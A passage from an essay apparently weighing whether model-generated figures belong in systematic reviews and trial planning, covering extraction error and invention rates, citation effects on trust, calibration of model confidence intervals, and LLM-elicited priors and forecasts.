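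Research on numbers from machines is also mixed. Across five studies, Kim et al. (2021) found that consumers rated information from an AI more highly when its numbers were precise, because they trusted it more, though the effect depended on how accurate the AI was. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports the opposite result from an experiment that showed 3,422 US adults a made-up personal risk of kidney cancer. When the figure was a whole number, 7 to 10% more of them found it highly believable, but the number of decimals explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings.

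Invented numbers influence language models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much more a source influenced models when its description of a sound method included statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Asking a second model whether a figure looks credible may therefore give a reviewer little protection against invented figures.

This research gives the strict rule some support, but less than the argument from provenance does. Precision raises trust in some settings and lowers it in others, and excluding untraced figures would make sense even if precision had no effect on trust.

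### Opinion and second-hand data

Reviews already use numbers that don't come directly from a study's report. Reviewers copy results from earlier reviews, write to trial authors for unpublished averages and sometimes ask experts to estimate a quantity that nobody has measured. It seems inconsistent to accept all of these but reject a model's figure.

Second-hand data can still be traced to a measurement, although the longer route leaves more room for copying errors. An earlier review names the trial, and an author who emails an average can share the data behind it.

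Expert estimates are harder to distinguish from a model's guesses. An expert who puts a response rate at 75% draws on years of reading and practice, and may be unable to name a study that supports the number. Reviewers can ask the expert for reasons and report the estimate as opinion instead of pooling it as if it were a trial result. But a rule that excludes every number without a measurement behind it would also exclude the expert's estimate, so the objection succeeds on this point. Supporters can still apply the rule to anything presented as a study result, but they need a separate argument against a model's openly labelled guess, such as evidence that it is less accurate than an expert's.

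### Correct figures lost to the rule

If nine in ten of a model's untraced figures were right, the rule would discard nine good figures for every bad one. But nobody can tell which are good without finding their sources, and once someone finds a figure's source, the rule no longer excludes it. Accepting all untraced figures is risky because a review needs many numbers. If each of 20 figures has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At 99% per figure, it is 82%.

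The rule wrongly excludes a figure when its source exists but the search misses it. The automatic checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues left many traceable results uncertified, so reviewers should search by hand before discarding anything important. A blank cell can also bias a review if the missing results differ systematically from the available ones. But an invented value hides the gap, while a blank lets readers see it and reviewers ask the trial's authors for the missing result.

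So the objection fails for study results, as long as reviewers search properly. It is stronger when researchers are planning a trial, because they must assume some response rate and a rough figure may be better than none.

### Sources found afterwards

A user who doubts the "78.4%" can look for a trial that reports it. If the user finds the same number in the trial report for the same drug, group, outcome and time point, the review can take the figure from there. The objection then succeeds, and the strict rule allows the figure because it now has a source.

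Asking the chatbot to supply the source is much less safe, as Emsley's three false references show. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), which proposes a way to check a model's numbers against their supposed source data, warns that even a model that cites the right dataset may give the wrong figure. Its example is an answer that puts the Philippines' 2024 economic growth at 6% when the World Bank's figure was 5.7%.

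A citation may also make people less careful. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), users tend to trust answers that contain references, even fabricated ones, until they check them. In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations lowered trust, so some readers notice a poor match, but a false reference with a plausible title would be harder to catch.

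A drug may have many trials, each with several doses and time points, so a reviewer who searches for a source to fit a chatbot's figure of 78% will often find a result close to it. The reviewer may then accept a result that the review's own criteria would not have selected. Reviewers can prevent this by deciding in advance which outcome and time point they want and then copying whatever value the trial report gives. They may use a chatbot's figure to find the report, but it should not influence which number they take from it.

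## The case for letting models extract figures while people check them

The strict rule accepts a chatbot's figure once somebody has found it in a trial report. Supporters of a more permissive approach would start with the report. Reviewers would upload each paper, ask the model for the numbers the review needs, and have a person check its answers against the text. Every figure that passes the check would meet the demand for a source, leaving only error rates in dispute.

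Two reviewers commonly extract the same data independently and then settle their differences. Supporters would have a model do one of the extractions, arguing that a model seldom invents a number when it has the paper and that people make extraction errors too.

### Errors in human extraction

A 2017 methodological review found at least one extraction error in up to 63% of the studies in systematic reviews, according to a presentation on AI extraction by Gartlehner, who has led several tests of it. The error rate for single numbers is lower, because a study is included in the 63% if even one of its numbers is wrong. If an extractor gets 5% of items wrong and each study has 20 items, 64% of studies would have at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰).

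Error rates per item vary a lot. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, cite an experiment in which 87 reviewers had error rates of 28.3% to 31.2%. Experience made little difference, and the reviewers did worse on statistical results than on descriptions of the participants. In the paper's own test, a customised ChatGPT and a human reviewer both extracted data from 20 studies. The model was right and the person wrong in 3.25% of the fields in one review and 1.16% in the other. The person's error rates were at least that high, because these figures leave out the fields that both got wrong.

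### A comparison inside six working reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on both methods, which it compared in six ongoing systematic reviews. One group extracted data the traditional way. In the other, Claude (2.1, 3 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the values and a reviewer verified them. Adjudicators who did not know which method had produced a value then compared the values from both groups with a reference standard, for 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

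People working without the model made errors in 11.0% of items, and people checking the model made errors in 9.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.7% and 2.5%. Using the model saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Most errors in both groups were omissions, and about 99% of the values each group entered were correct.

With about 148 items in the average study, each method left roughly four major errors per study. In the assisted group, those errors remained after a human check. No group used Claude's output unchecked, so the comparison can't show how many errors the reviewers removed.

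*Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, a 2025 evaluation of 107 trials of complementary medicine, found that two models were at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help. If the true rates were close to those minimums, the human help removed roughly two in five errors. Extraction time fell from 86.9 to 14.7 minutes.

There is less randomised evidence. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a trial that randomly assigns one third of its participants to check a model's output and two thirds to human double extraction. All of them extract event counts and group sizes from ten sleep medicine trials, and the main measure is the percentage of correct extractions. The team planned to publish in 2026. Elicit's product page for its extraction tool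 cites a randomised trial in which the tool had a hallucination rate of 1.0%, but a vendor's page is weak support.

### Invented values when the model has the paper

Tests of extraction often report overall accuracy, which hides how many errors are inventions. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, separated inventions from other errors. They gave three models from 2024 a set of 36 studies whose data had already been extracted by hand for Japan's sepsis guidelines. Each session covered 504 cells of background information, such as study design and participants, and 208 cells of outcome data, such as deaths. Two evaluators judged every cell.

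The models filled between 81.6% and 92.4% of the background cells without error. For outcomes, the error-free share was 80.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet, 64.4% for ChatGPT-4o and 27.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the errors were omissions. In the first session, Gemini left out 136 of the 208 outcome values, although the papers contained them. Its error-free share rose to 63.0% when prompted to review and improve its answer.

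In the first session of Oami and colleagues' study, with the original prompt, Claude and ChatGPT each invented two outcome values and Gemini invented one, which is 1% of cells or less. The paper reports inventions as a share of outcome errors, and that share was highest for Claude, at 10.0%, against 4.5% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for Gemini. Claude made the fewest errors, so each invention is a larger share of its total. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the counts to three for Claude and five for each of the others, though such small numbers could differ by chance.

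Even when the average error rate is low, the rate can be higher for the data that matter most. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) tested Elicit and ChatGPT-4o on 30 articles from three reviews. Each tool answered three questions per article, one each about the participants, the study design and the review's primary outcome, for 180 answers in all. Seven answers (4%) contained what the team calls confabulations. Five of these included values that appear nowhere in the article, one gave a real value under the wrong label, and one made a sound calculation from the wrong numbers. Six of the seven were among the 60 answers about the primary outcome, a rate of 10%. An answer could contain several values, so the rate per value was lower.

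Other tests with older models found similar rates. Martin, Roussi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Use of ChatGPT in Data Extraction*, ran ChatGPT 4.0 repeatedly on the same four documents over five weeks. It gave incorrect data in 17.5% of instances, left data out in 9.7% and invented data in 1.2%. Its accuracy varied with no clear trend, even though the prompt stayed the same. Training slides from Cochrane summarise an early test of Claude 2, which made six errors in 160 items from ten trials. Four were omissions, one was a rounding error, and the only major error was a set of invented data for a treatment group.

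If a model invented 1% of the values it extracted, a review that needs ten numbers from each of 30 trials would contain about three invented values before anyone checked them. These would probably be spread unevenly. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* describes a test in which two researchers separately had the model extract data from trials of exercise to prevent falls. According to Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, 5.2% of the data were false because the model made up outcome values that it should have reported as missing. Its answers were reproducible 94.1% of the time overall, but 77.2% of the time when the paper did not explicitly report the information. This fits the earlier evidence that models tend to fill gaps, and it means a second run can expose some of the invented values.

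A more recent case study found no inventions but many wrong values. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), used a commercial review platform to repeat a human review of the costs of metastatic pancreatic cancer. On average, 72.9% of the extracted items were correct, 13.4% incorrect, 7.9% missing and 5.3% incomplete. Among cost items, 25.4% were incorrect. The team credits the absence of inventions to the platform's design, which limits the model to the uploaded papers. However, the people who classified the errors had no separate category for invented data, so some of the incorrect values could be inventions. The drug company Astellas sponsored the work.

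Newer models have not always been much better at extracting numbers. *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* describes a system that was 72.6% accurate with GPT-4o on the papers used to develop it and 75.3% accurate with o3, a later reasoning model, on a second set. On a third set, it was 96.3% accurate with GPT-4o. The choice of papers and variables can therefore affect accuracy more than the choice of model, so high accuracy on one review does not reliably predict accuracy on the next. The developers judged the system promising for text but still inadequate for numbers.

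### Whether models follow the text or their memory

Even when a model has been given the paper, it may report a well-known trial's result from memory and so miss a correction or update in the paper.

*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) reversed the results of real trials to test whether models answer from the text they are given or from prior knowledge. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 had to say whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its single primary endpoint, the main outcome the trial set out to test. They were right in 96% to 97% of cases with the title and abstract, 79% to 88% with the title alone, and 63% to 67% with only the DOI, the code that identifies an article online. Answering "positive" every time would have scored 58.4%, so the DOI helped only a little.

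The researchers then rewrote the sentences that gave the main result, turning successful trials into failures and failed ones into successes. They changed as little else as possible and kept the same title for 237 of the 250 trials, so a model could still recognise the trial. A model that relied on memory would have given the original result, but GPT-5.2 followed the altered text in 99% of cases, Gemini in 98% and Claude in 96%. When the researchers added the real DOI, the figures were 99%, 97% and 95%.

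Claude recognised 99% of the trials rewritten as failures but only 92% of those rewritten as successes, and the second figure fell to 90% when the DOI was included. Memory may explain part of this difference, although some of the rewritten abstracts may have been less clear.

This is strong evidence that current models follow a result stated plainly in the text. It is weaker evidence about data extraction, because the models only had to choose between two words, and a standard error in a crowded table is much harder to read than a sentence about whether a trial succeeded. Every altered abstract contained a result, so the test could not show what a model does when a paper reports none.

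Oami and colleagues' results offer some evidence on whether models take numbers from memory. Training data are more likely to include open-access papers than paywalled ones, so a model that relied on memory should do better on the open ones. ChatGPT-4o made no errors in 60.5% of outcome cells for open papers and 67.2% for paywalled ones, and Claude 3 Sonnet made none in 78.6% and 83.6%. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on open papers, with 32.9% against 20.1%. The intervals around all these figures are wide, but the results show no sign that the models relied mainly on memory.

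### Agreement between two models

Some teams hope to reduce the human work further by running two models and checking only the values where the models differ. Gong and colleagues report that this cut hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. They used GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both from early 2024, on publications from ten prostate cancer trials. They refined their prompts on five publications and tested the models on 17 others, with 23 variables for each.

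Of the 391 pairs of answers in the test, 342 (87%) agreed. GPT-4-turbo invented data in 2.29% of all its answers and Claude in 2.76%. The 2.5% figure comes from these two rates. Among the pairs that agreed, the rate of invented data was 0.25%, or about one answer.

Most of the inventions were in the other 49 pairs, where the models disagreed, but comparing the answers did not correct any of them. Averaged over publications, 27% of GPT-4-turbo's answers and 41% of Claude's in those pairs contained invented data. The gain therefore depends on a person checking the disagreements.

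The answers that agreed were 94% accurate, which leaves about 20 errors. Nearly all of these must have been omissions, because precision (the share of reported values that were right) rounded to 100%, while the models together missed about 8% of the values they should have found. When two models miss the same value, their blank cells count as agreement, and a reviewer who trusts agreement would record that the trial did not report the result.

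Next, the researchers showed each model the other's answer in the 49 disputed cases and asked it to reconsider. The models then agreed on 25 more, but only 76% of these answers were accurate, and 8.3% contained invented data. That rate of invention is at least three times the rate for either model working alone, although the estimate is based on very few cases. Agreement is informative when the two answers are independent, but a model that has seen the other's number may simply adopt it.

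Even separate answers are not fully independent, because the same passages can cause errors in both models. In the test by Helms Andersen and colleagues, Elicit made errors on 10 of 90 questions and ChatGPT on 14. If the errors had been unrelated, we would expect both tools to be wrong on about 1.6 of the same questions (10 × 14 / 90). They were both wrong on four, all involving data in tables. They gave the same wrong answer only once, so comparing their answers would still have exposed the other three.

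### Numbers that lose their context

Suppose a paper reports that compassion predicts burnout among nurses, with a correlation of −0.31. To use that figure in a meta-analysis, a reviewer also has to record the predictor, the outcome, the statistical method, and the group or condition the figure applies to. If any of these is wrong, the review will misattribute the figure, even if the number is correct.

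Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested whether models keep these details together. They gave 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, engineering and social science, to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, a large open model. The questions began with a single detail, such as the sample size, and built up to complete records.

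They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (P, here the share of the model's records that are right) with recall (R, the share of the true records that it finds):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. On average, the models scored 0.70 for sample sizes. They scored 0.26 for pairs of variables in the correct roles, and adding the statistical method reduced this to 0.21. Both models scored 0.00 for complete records, with the condition and the effect size.

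Many of the wrong records combined real details incorrectly. In the tasks on pairs of variables, 15.5% of the wrong records had the predictor and outcome reversed. Some of these swaps would do no harm in a meta-analysis, because a simple correlation is the same in both directions, but swapping the variables usually changes a regression coefficient. In the two hardest tasks, 21.6% of the wrong records had a real pair of variables matched with the wrong method, effect size or condition. This happened most often in papers that analysed the same variables several times.

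There are good reasons to doubt the F1 score of zero. Tan and D'Souza report that the models found 45% of the complete records in papers with one to five results and 32% in papers with more than 30, and a model that finds a third of the records can't have an F1 of zero under the same scoring. They also report that each field's papers total about 20,000 tokens, which at around ten papers per field is about 2,000 tokens each, far too short for full articles. If the 20,000 figure isn't a misprint, the models were missing much of the text. One person prepared all the correct answers, and another language model decided the borderline matches.

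The task was also harder than the extraction most reviews require. The models had to list every association in a paper, which could mean dozens, whereas a reviewer usually asks for one outcome in named groups at a chosen time. A focused question removes many chances to mix up results.

The general pattern is still believable because other tests found similar results. Sercombe and colleagues found that the model's entries matched the human reviewer's in about 90% of fields for study and participant characteristics but only 77.5% of fields for statistical results. When the model inserted wrong information, the information usually came from elsewhere in the paper. In several cases, the model gave the number of people at the start of a study as the number at follow-up. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise found that most of the unsupported numbers in papers by research agents were real values in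 the wrong place.

### Why a check can miss a real number

Suppose 120 patients in a trial receive a drug, 106 attend the final visit, and 83 of those respond. The review's protocol specifies the response rate among everyone who started treatment, which is 83 out of 120, or 69.2%. The model enters 83 out of 106, or 78.3%. A person who checks this entry by searching the paper for "83" and "106" will find both numbers, probably in the same row of a table, and may well approve it.

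The same search would have caught an invented value, because the paper would not contain it. The quickest check therefore works best against the rarest kind of error and worst against a more common one. Some systems link each value to its place in the paper, which makes the number faster to find, but a person still has to read the row label, the column heading and often a footnote, and compare them with the review's protocol.

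Careful checkers can also disagree about what counts as correct. In the study by Oami and colleagues, the two evaluators agreed on whether an outcome cell contained an error in 75.8% to 87.2% of cells, depending on the model. They disagreed on at least one cell in eight, even though their job was to judge those cells. A single reviewer who has to check hundreds of cells is unlikely to be more reliable.

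Reviewers may do worse if they see the model's answer first, as the radiologists described earlier did, because a plausible number already in the cell gives them little reason to look for another.

Having the person extract the values independently avoids this problem. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a model and a person each get 10% of values wrong and their errors are unrelated. Both will be wrong on 1% of values, and they will seldom give the same wrong number, so comparing the two sets exposes almost every error. If the person instead checks the model's answers and catches 70% of its errors, 3% of the values will still be wrong. A confusing table can lead both to make the same error, but comparing independent extractions still catches more errors than checking the model's answers.

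Helms Andersen and colleagues propose a version of this arrangement in which one person extracts the data, a model does the same separately, and a second person looks only at the differences. This keeps more of the protection of double extraction than the arrangement Gartlehner and colleagues tested, in which a reviewer verifies the model's output, but it saves less time. In the six reviews, the results of the two methods agreed on 77.2% of items, so someone comparing them would have had about 34 differences to settle in an average study.

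Supporters of checked extraction can fairly reply that, despite its weaknesses, it did at least as well as human-only extraction in those reviews. People who hold the strict view have no good answer to this if a team applies the same standard to people and models. But the result is an average over all kinds of data, and models are much less reliable on outcomes than on descriptions of studies. It would be sensible for a person to check the model's entries for study design, location and participants, but to extract the outcome numbers without first seeing the model's.

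Sometimes the person or the model will record a number where the other leaves a blank. If the model left the blank, it probably missed a value, since omissions are its most common error when extracting outcomes. If only the model recorded a number, someone should check the paper and its supplements before using the number, because invented values are most likely to appear in these cases.

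## The case for using model figures as labelled estimates

Careful extraction can't supply a figure that no study has measured. A team planning the first trial of a new drug still has to assume a response rate to work out how many patients to recruit. Supporters of the third view would let the team use a model's guess, based on reports about similar drugs, as a prediction or as a prior (a starting estimate that researchers update with data), but never as a study result.

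Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, makes a similar distinction for opinion polls between measuring something that exists and can be quantified and forecasting an outcome that has not happened yet. Recht sees nothing wrong with modelling when the aim is to forecast. By that standard, a model's guess need not be based on patient data, but the model needs a good record of accuracy for both its estimates and the intervals around them.

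### Intervals with no sample behind them

In a trial of n patients with a response rate of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

so four times as many patients make the confidence interval half as wide. When a model writes an interval without data, no n enters the process. The interval is at best a statement of uncertainty about the answer, which statisticians call a credible interval, or a prediction interval if it concerns a future result. The only way to test such intervals is to measure their coverage over many questions.

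The width of the interval matters because it implies a sample size, even if there was no sample. Suppose a model guesses a response rate of 75% with a 95% interval of 56% to 94%. A trial would need about 20 patients for that precision, but about 450 for an interval of 71% to 79%. Now suppose a team uses the guess as a prior and then runs a trial in which 24 of 40 patients respond, or 60%. With the wide interval, the guess counts as 15 responders out of 20, and the updated estimate is 39 out of 60, or 65%. With the narrow interval, the updated estimate is about 74%, so the trial has barely changed it. If the model's information did not justify the narrow interval, false precision has given the guess too much weight relative to the trial data.

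### How often the intervals contain the truth

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested three small models on FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% confidence intervals contained the right answer 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

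Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only part of the range of answers its information supports and treats that part as the whole range. If that part holds 65% of the probability, a model asked for 99% confidence will give an interval that includes nearly all of that part but still covers only about 65%. This fits the flat results, but it is an assumption that they did not test separately. Training that rewards guessing may also contribute.

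In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on questions closer to real research. They asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs, and computed the correct answers from raw data so that the models could not repeat a published number. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time.

Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained 42.6% of the true values, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Opus and about 90% for Haiku. More reasoning effort did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium effort, then barely changed. Across all the reasoning models, extra effort widened the intervals without significantly improving coverage.

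The estimates were also biased low. On questions from NHANES, a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. Hobor and colleagues compared the estimates with a fixed guess of 50%. The models were closer than the fixed guess on 97.5% of questions where the true figure was under 20%, but consistently guessing low would also produce that result. They were closer on only 57.8% of questions where the true figure was over 50%. If reviewers used such estimates to fill gaps in a table of prevalence figures, the errors would mostly be in the same direction and would not average out.

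Web search had mixed effects in a preliminary test with 25 questions from each of the four datasets. It raised the median error by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 5.5 to 2.6, but that change could be due to chance. Hobor and colleagues suspect that search results interfere with what a model has already learned. Errors may also have risen because nobody had published the exact answers, so a search would tend to return figures for a different group or year.

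The wording of the questions may explain some of the poor coverage. One published example asks for "a 95% confidence interval". For a large survey, this interval would be narrow because it reflects only sampling error. A model may therefore have given the interval the survey would report, when the test required one wide enough to reflect the model's own uncertainty.

Later tests found better coverage. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models to forecast 1,000 quantities in the news and let them search an archive of older articles. The models' 90% intervals contained between 61.5% and 79.1% of the outcomes. Extra effort usually helped here. For example, it raised Opus 4.5's coverage from 65.4% to 72.6%. Coverage fell as the numbers got larger, from above 80% for most models on values between 1 and 10 to below 65% on values over 100,000.

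*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the best results. Vivalt explicitly prompted the models to allow for uncertainty about the effect and for sampling variation. For five of the six models, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the reported effects. For GPT-5.1, the oldest model, they contained 65.3%.

Improvements between models can't explain all of these differences. GPT-5.1's 90% intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes in the news test, while the 95% intervals of its successor, GPT-5.2, covered 20.0% of the population statistics. Coverage depends heavily on the questions and the prompt, so good coverage in one field doesn't show that a model's intervals are reliable in another.

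How well a model judges its own accuracy also depends on how exact the answer has to be. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked eleven models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could calculate the real chance from US life tables. For guesses within one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, but the real chance was 9.6%. On easier questions, they tended to be underconfident. This is a reason to distrust a response rate given to a decimal place more than a rough range from the same model.

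### Widening an interval to match past errors

If a model is overconfident by a steady amount, researchers can correct its intervals without changing the model. One method, conformal prediction, uses the model's errors on questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues divided each error by the width of the model's interval, then chose a multiplier large enough to cover the required share of these ratios. With 99 such calibration questions and a target of 95%, the multiplier is the 95th smallest ratio. The new interval is

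estimate ± multiplier × original width

Suppose a model estimates that 18% of people have a condition, with an interval of 16% to 20%, which is 4 percentage points wide. If past errors show that the margin on each side should be three times that width, the new interval is 18 ± 12, or 6% to 30%.

The corrected interval is six times as wide as the original. Hobor and colleagues typically needed multipliers of 2 to 5. They describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but their formula applies the multiplier on both sides of the estimate, so the intervals became four to ten times as wide. Coverage then came close to 95% for most combinations of model and dataset. Epstein and colleagues used a version that adds the same amount to each end of every interval. It brought coverage to about 99%, and a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses improved by more than half.

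The calibration set can be small, but a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 questions for each model and field. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15, but with only 15 the rule would require the 16th smallest of 15 ratios, which doesn't exist.

The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the calibration questions, as they would if both sets came from randomly dividing a single pool. A multiplier based on questions about salaries may be far too small for questions about disease. Even with similar questions, the 95% is an average, so coverage can be higher on easy questions and lower on hard ones. The correction also doesn't change the estimate itself. If 40% of people have the condition in the example, the interval of 6% to 30% still excludes the true value.

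This assumption is hard to meet in evidence synthesis. Researchers most need a model's guess where no study has reported an answer, but calibration requires questions with known answers. Models have probably learned more about the well-studied topics that supply those questions, so their errors on neglected topics may be larger than the multiplier allows for.

### Forecasts of experiments

One way around this problem is to have models forecast study results before they are public. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues made an early attempt in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, using GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

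A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but it is little evidence that the model got their sizes right. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. A team that planned a trial assuming double the true effect would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed, because the number of participants required is proportional to one divided by the square of the effect. Combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

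Vivalt had newer models read the registered plans of economics studies and forecast the size of each effect in standard deviations of the outcome. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simple rule that used the average effect in the other papers. Most of the true effects were small, which made small errors easier to achieve, but Astra's average squared error of 0.021 was still about half the 0.040 from always predicting zero. Astra also tended to give wider intervals for effects that were harder to predict.

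These forecasts would be worthless as evidence of predictive skill if the models had memorised the results. Vivalt took several precautions:

- Each model forecast only papers whose results first appeared after its reported training cutoff, without access to the web.
- Searches of talks, abstracts, CVs and news reports looked for earlier disclosure of the findings, and one disclosed result was enough to exclude the whole paper.
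- The models had to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the study, but some for papers already excluded because of earlier disclosure, so this check can work.

Vivalt also removed the papers with the most accurate forecasts, up to about half of the sample, because leaked results would probably be among them. The forecasts for the remaining papers still beat the average-effect rule.

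This is strong evidence that current models can forecast some treatment effects they have not seen. It applies to well-described studies, nearly all randomised, and to results that Vivalt could match to a registered question. Fewer than half of the 3,068 candidate questions passed screening. The evidence does not establish whether models forecast drug trials equally well.

Simulated survey answers have a weaker record. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that simulated answers exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also calls them an unreliable replacement for people, and mainly studies other ways to use model predictions. A forecast of one average effect can be useful even if the simulated people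 behind it represent real people poorly.

### Priors from a model

A prior is most useful when data are scarce. In *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025) used a language model to set priors for adverse event rates in multicentre trials. They report that this predicted better than traditional meta-analytic methods, and they hope such priors will let researchers run smaller trials. Better predictions on data from completed trials do not yet show that a smaller trial would be safe.

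Zou and Liu (2026) ran a more demanding test in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, using regression, which estimates how features such as a house's size and age relate to an outcome such as its price. A language model supplied a starting estimate for each feature, and they compared the resulting predictions with those from the best conventional prior, which starts every feature at zero. With 20 observations, the model's estimates clearly helped on six of 18 outside problems, reducing error by 1.7% to 7.4%. They increased error by 8.8% to 57% on four problems and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four harmful cases used synthetic data with misleading descriptions.

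The gains did not depend on memorised data. On New York house sales from May and June 2026, which the model could not have seen, its prior cut the error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but the advantage was gone by 100. In three problems built on formulas from physics and economics, the model gave the right direction for every feature that mattered and zero for the rest, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in the survey experiments, so a model's guess may be a better guide to which effects to expect than to how large they are.

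The model's 95% intervals were unreliable here too, containing between 10% and 100% of the true values depending on the problem. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) also found that the more confident of ChatGPT's suggested priors were often worse than the vaguer ones. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a better way to decide how much weight to give a model. Its "equivalent sample size" is the number of observations from the field that an algorithm would have to be trained on to predict as well as the model does. If that number is 20, the model's prior should not be given the weight of 450 patients, however narrow its interval is.

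Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. In Zou and Liu's main tests, errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded prompts and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A team that treated those 20 answers as independent would make its interval about 4.5 times narrower (√20) without reducing the error. A safer method mixes the model's prior with a vague one and weights each according to the data. On the outside problems, this was never more than 7.5% worse than using whichever prior turned out to be better.

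### Predictions inside a randomised trial

A bad prior can pull the result of a study towards the wrong value. Another method avoids this by using the model only to explain differences between participants. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, obtain a prediction for each participant and then compare how far the treated and control groups differ from their predictions. In simplified form,

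effect = average of (outcome − prediction) in the treated group − the same average in the control group

Subtracting good predictions from people's actual outcomes removes much of the ordinary variation between them, which makes the estimate more precise. If every prediction is 10 points too high, both groups' averages fall by 10 and the difference between them stays the same. Less regular errors also cancel on average, because treatment is assigned at random and so neither group systematically gets worse predictions. The full method first uses the trial's own data to estimate how informative the predictions are, which keeps useless ones from adding much noise.

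Lowe and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. When they asked it directly whether each of 1,003 defendants would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. So they instead showed it pairs of people or papers, asked which would have the higher outcome, and turned its choices into scores.

The gains varied widely. In a trial of whether free access increases citations to scientific papers, the model scored papers on likely citations and on ten qualities such as writing and impact. For papers in *Science*, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. The trial had recorded only four other characteristics of each paper, so the model could add a lot by scoring the abstracts. A large trial of an algebra course gained as much precision as 3% more students would have added, and the study of defendants gained none.

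Randomisation protects the result only if the predictions are unrelated to who received the treatment. The papers in the citation trial dated from 2007, so GPT-4o-mini might have learned their later citation counts in training. The treatment may have affected those counts, in which case predictions based on them would bias the estimate. Lowe and colleagues found it somewhat reassuring that the ten quality scores helped more than the direct prediction of citations, which should have gained most from leaked counts. The model also never suggested *Science* when they asked where to submit the *Science* papers. Both checks are indirect, and a trial that finished after the model's training would be a safer test.

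### When the label is lost

The main objection to model estimates is that people copy numbers without their labels. A trial protocol might give "75% (model estimate)", a grant application might shorten this to "an expected response rate of 75%", and a later article might cite the protocol as evidence that 75% of patients respond. The figure would then have a real reference that doesn't support it. Bickley similarly warns that people may mistake simulated survey respondents for the population itself. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed results in research agents' papers, which shows that numbers can lose their context even without human copying.

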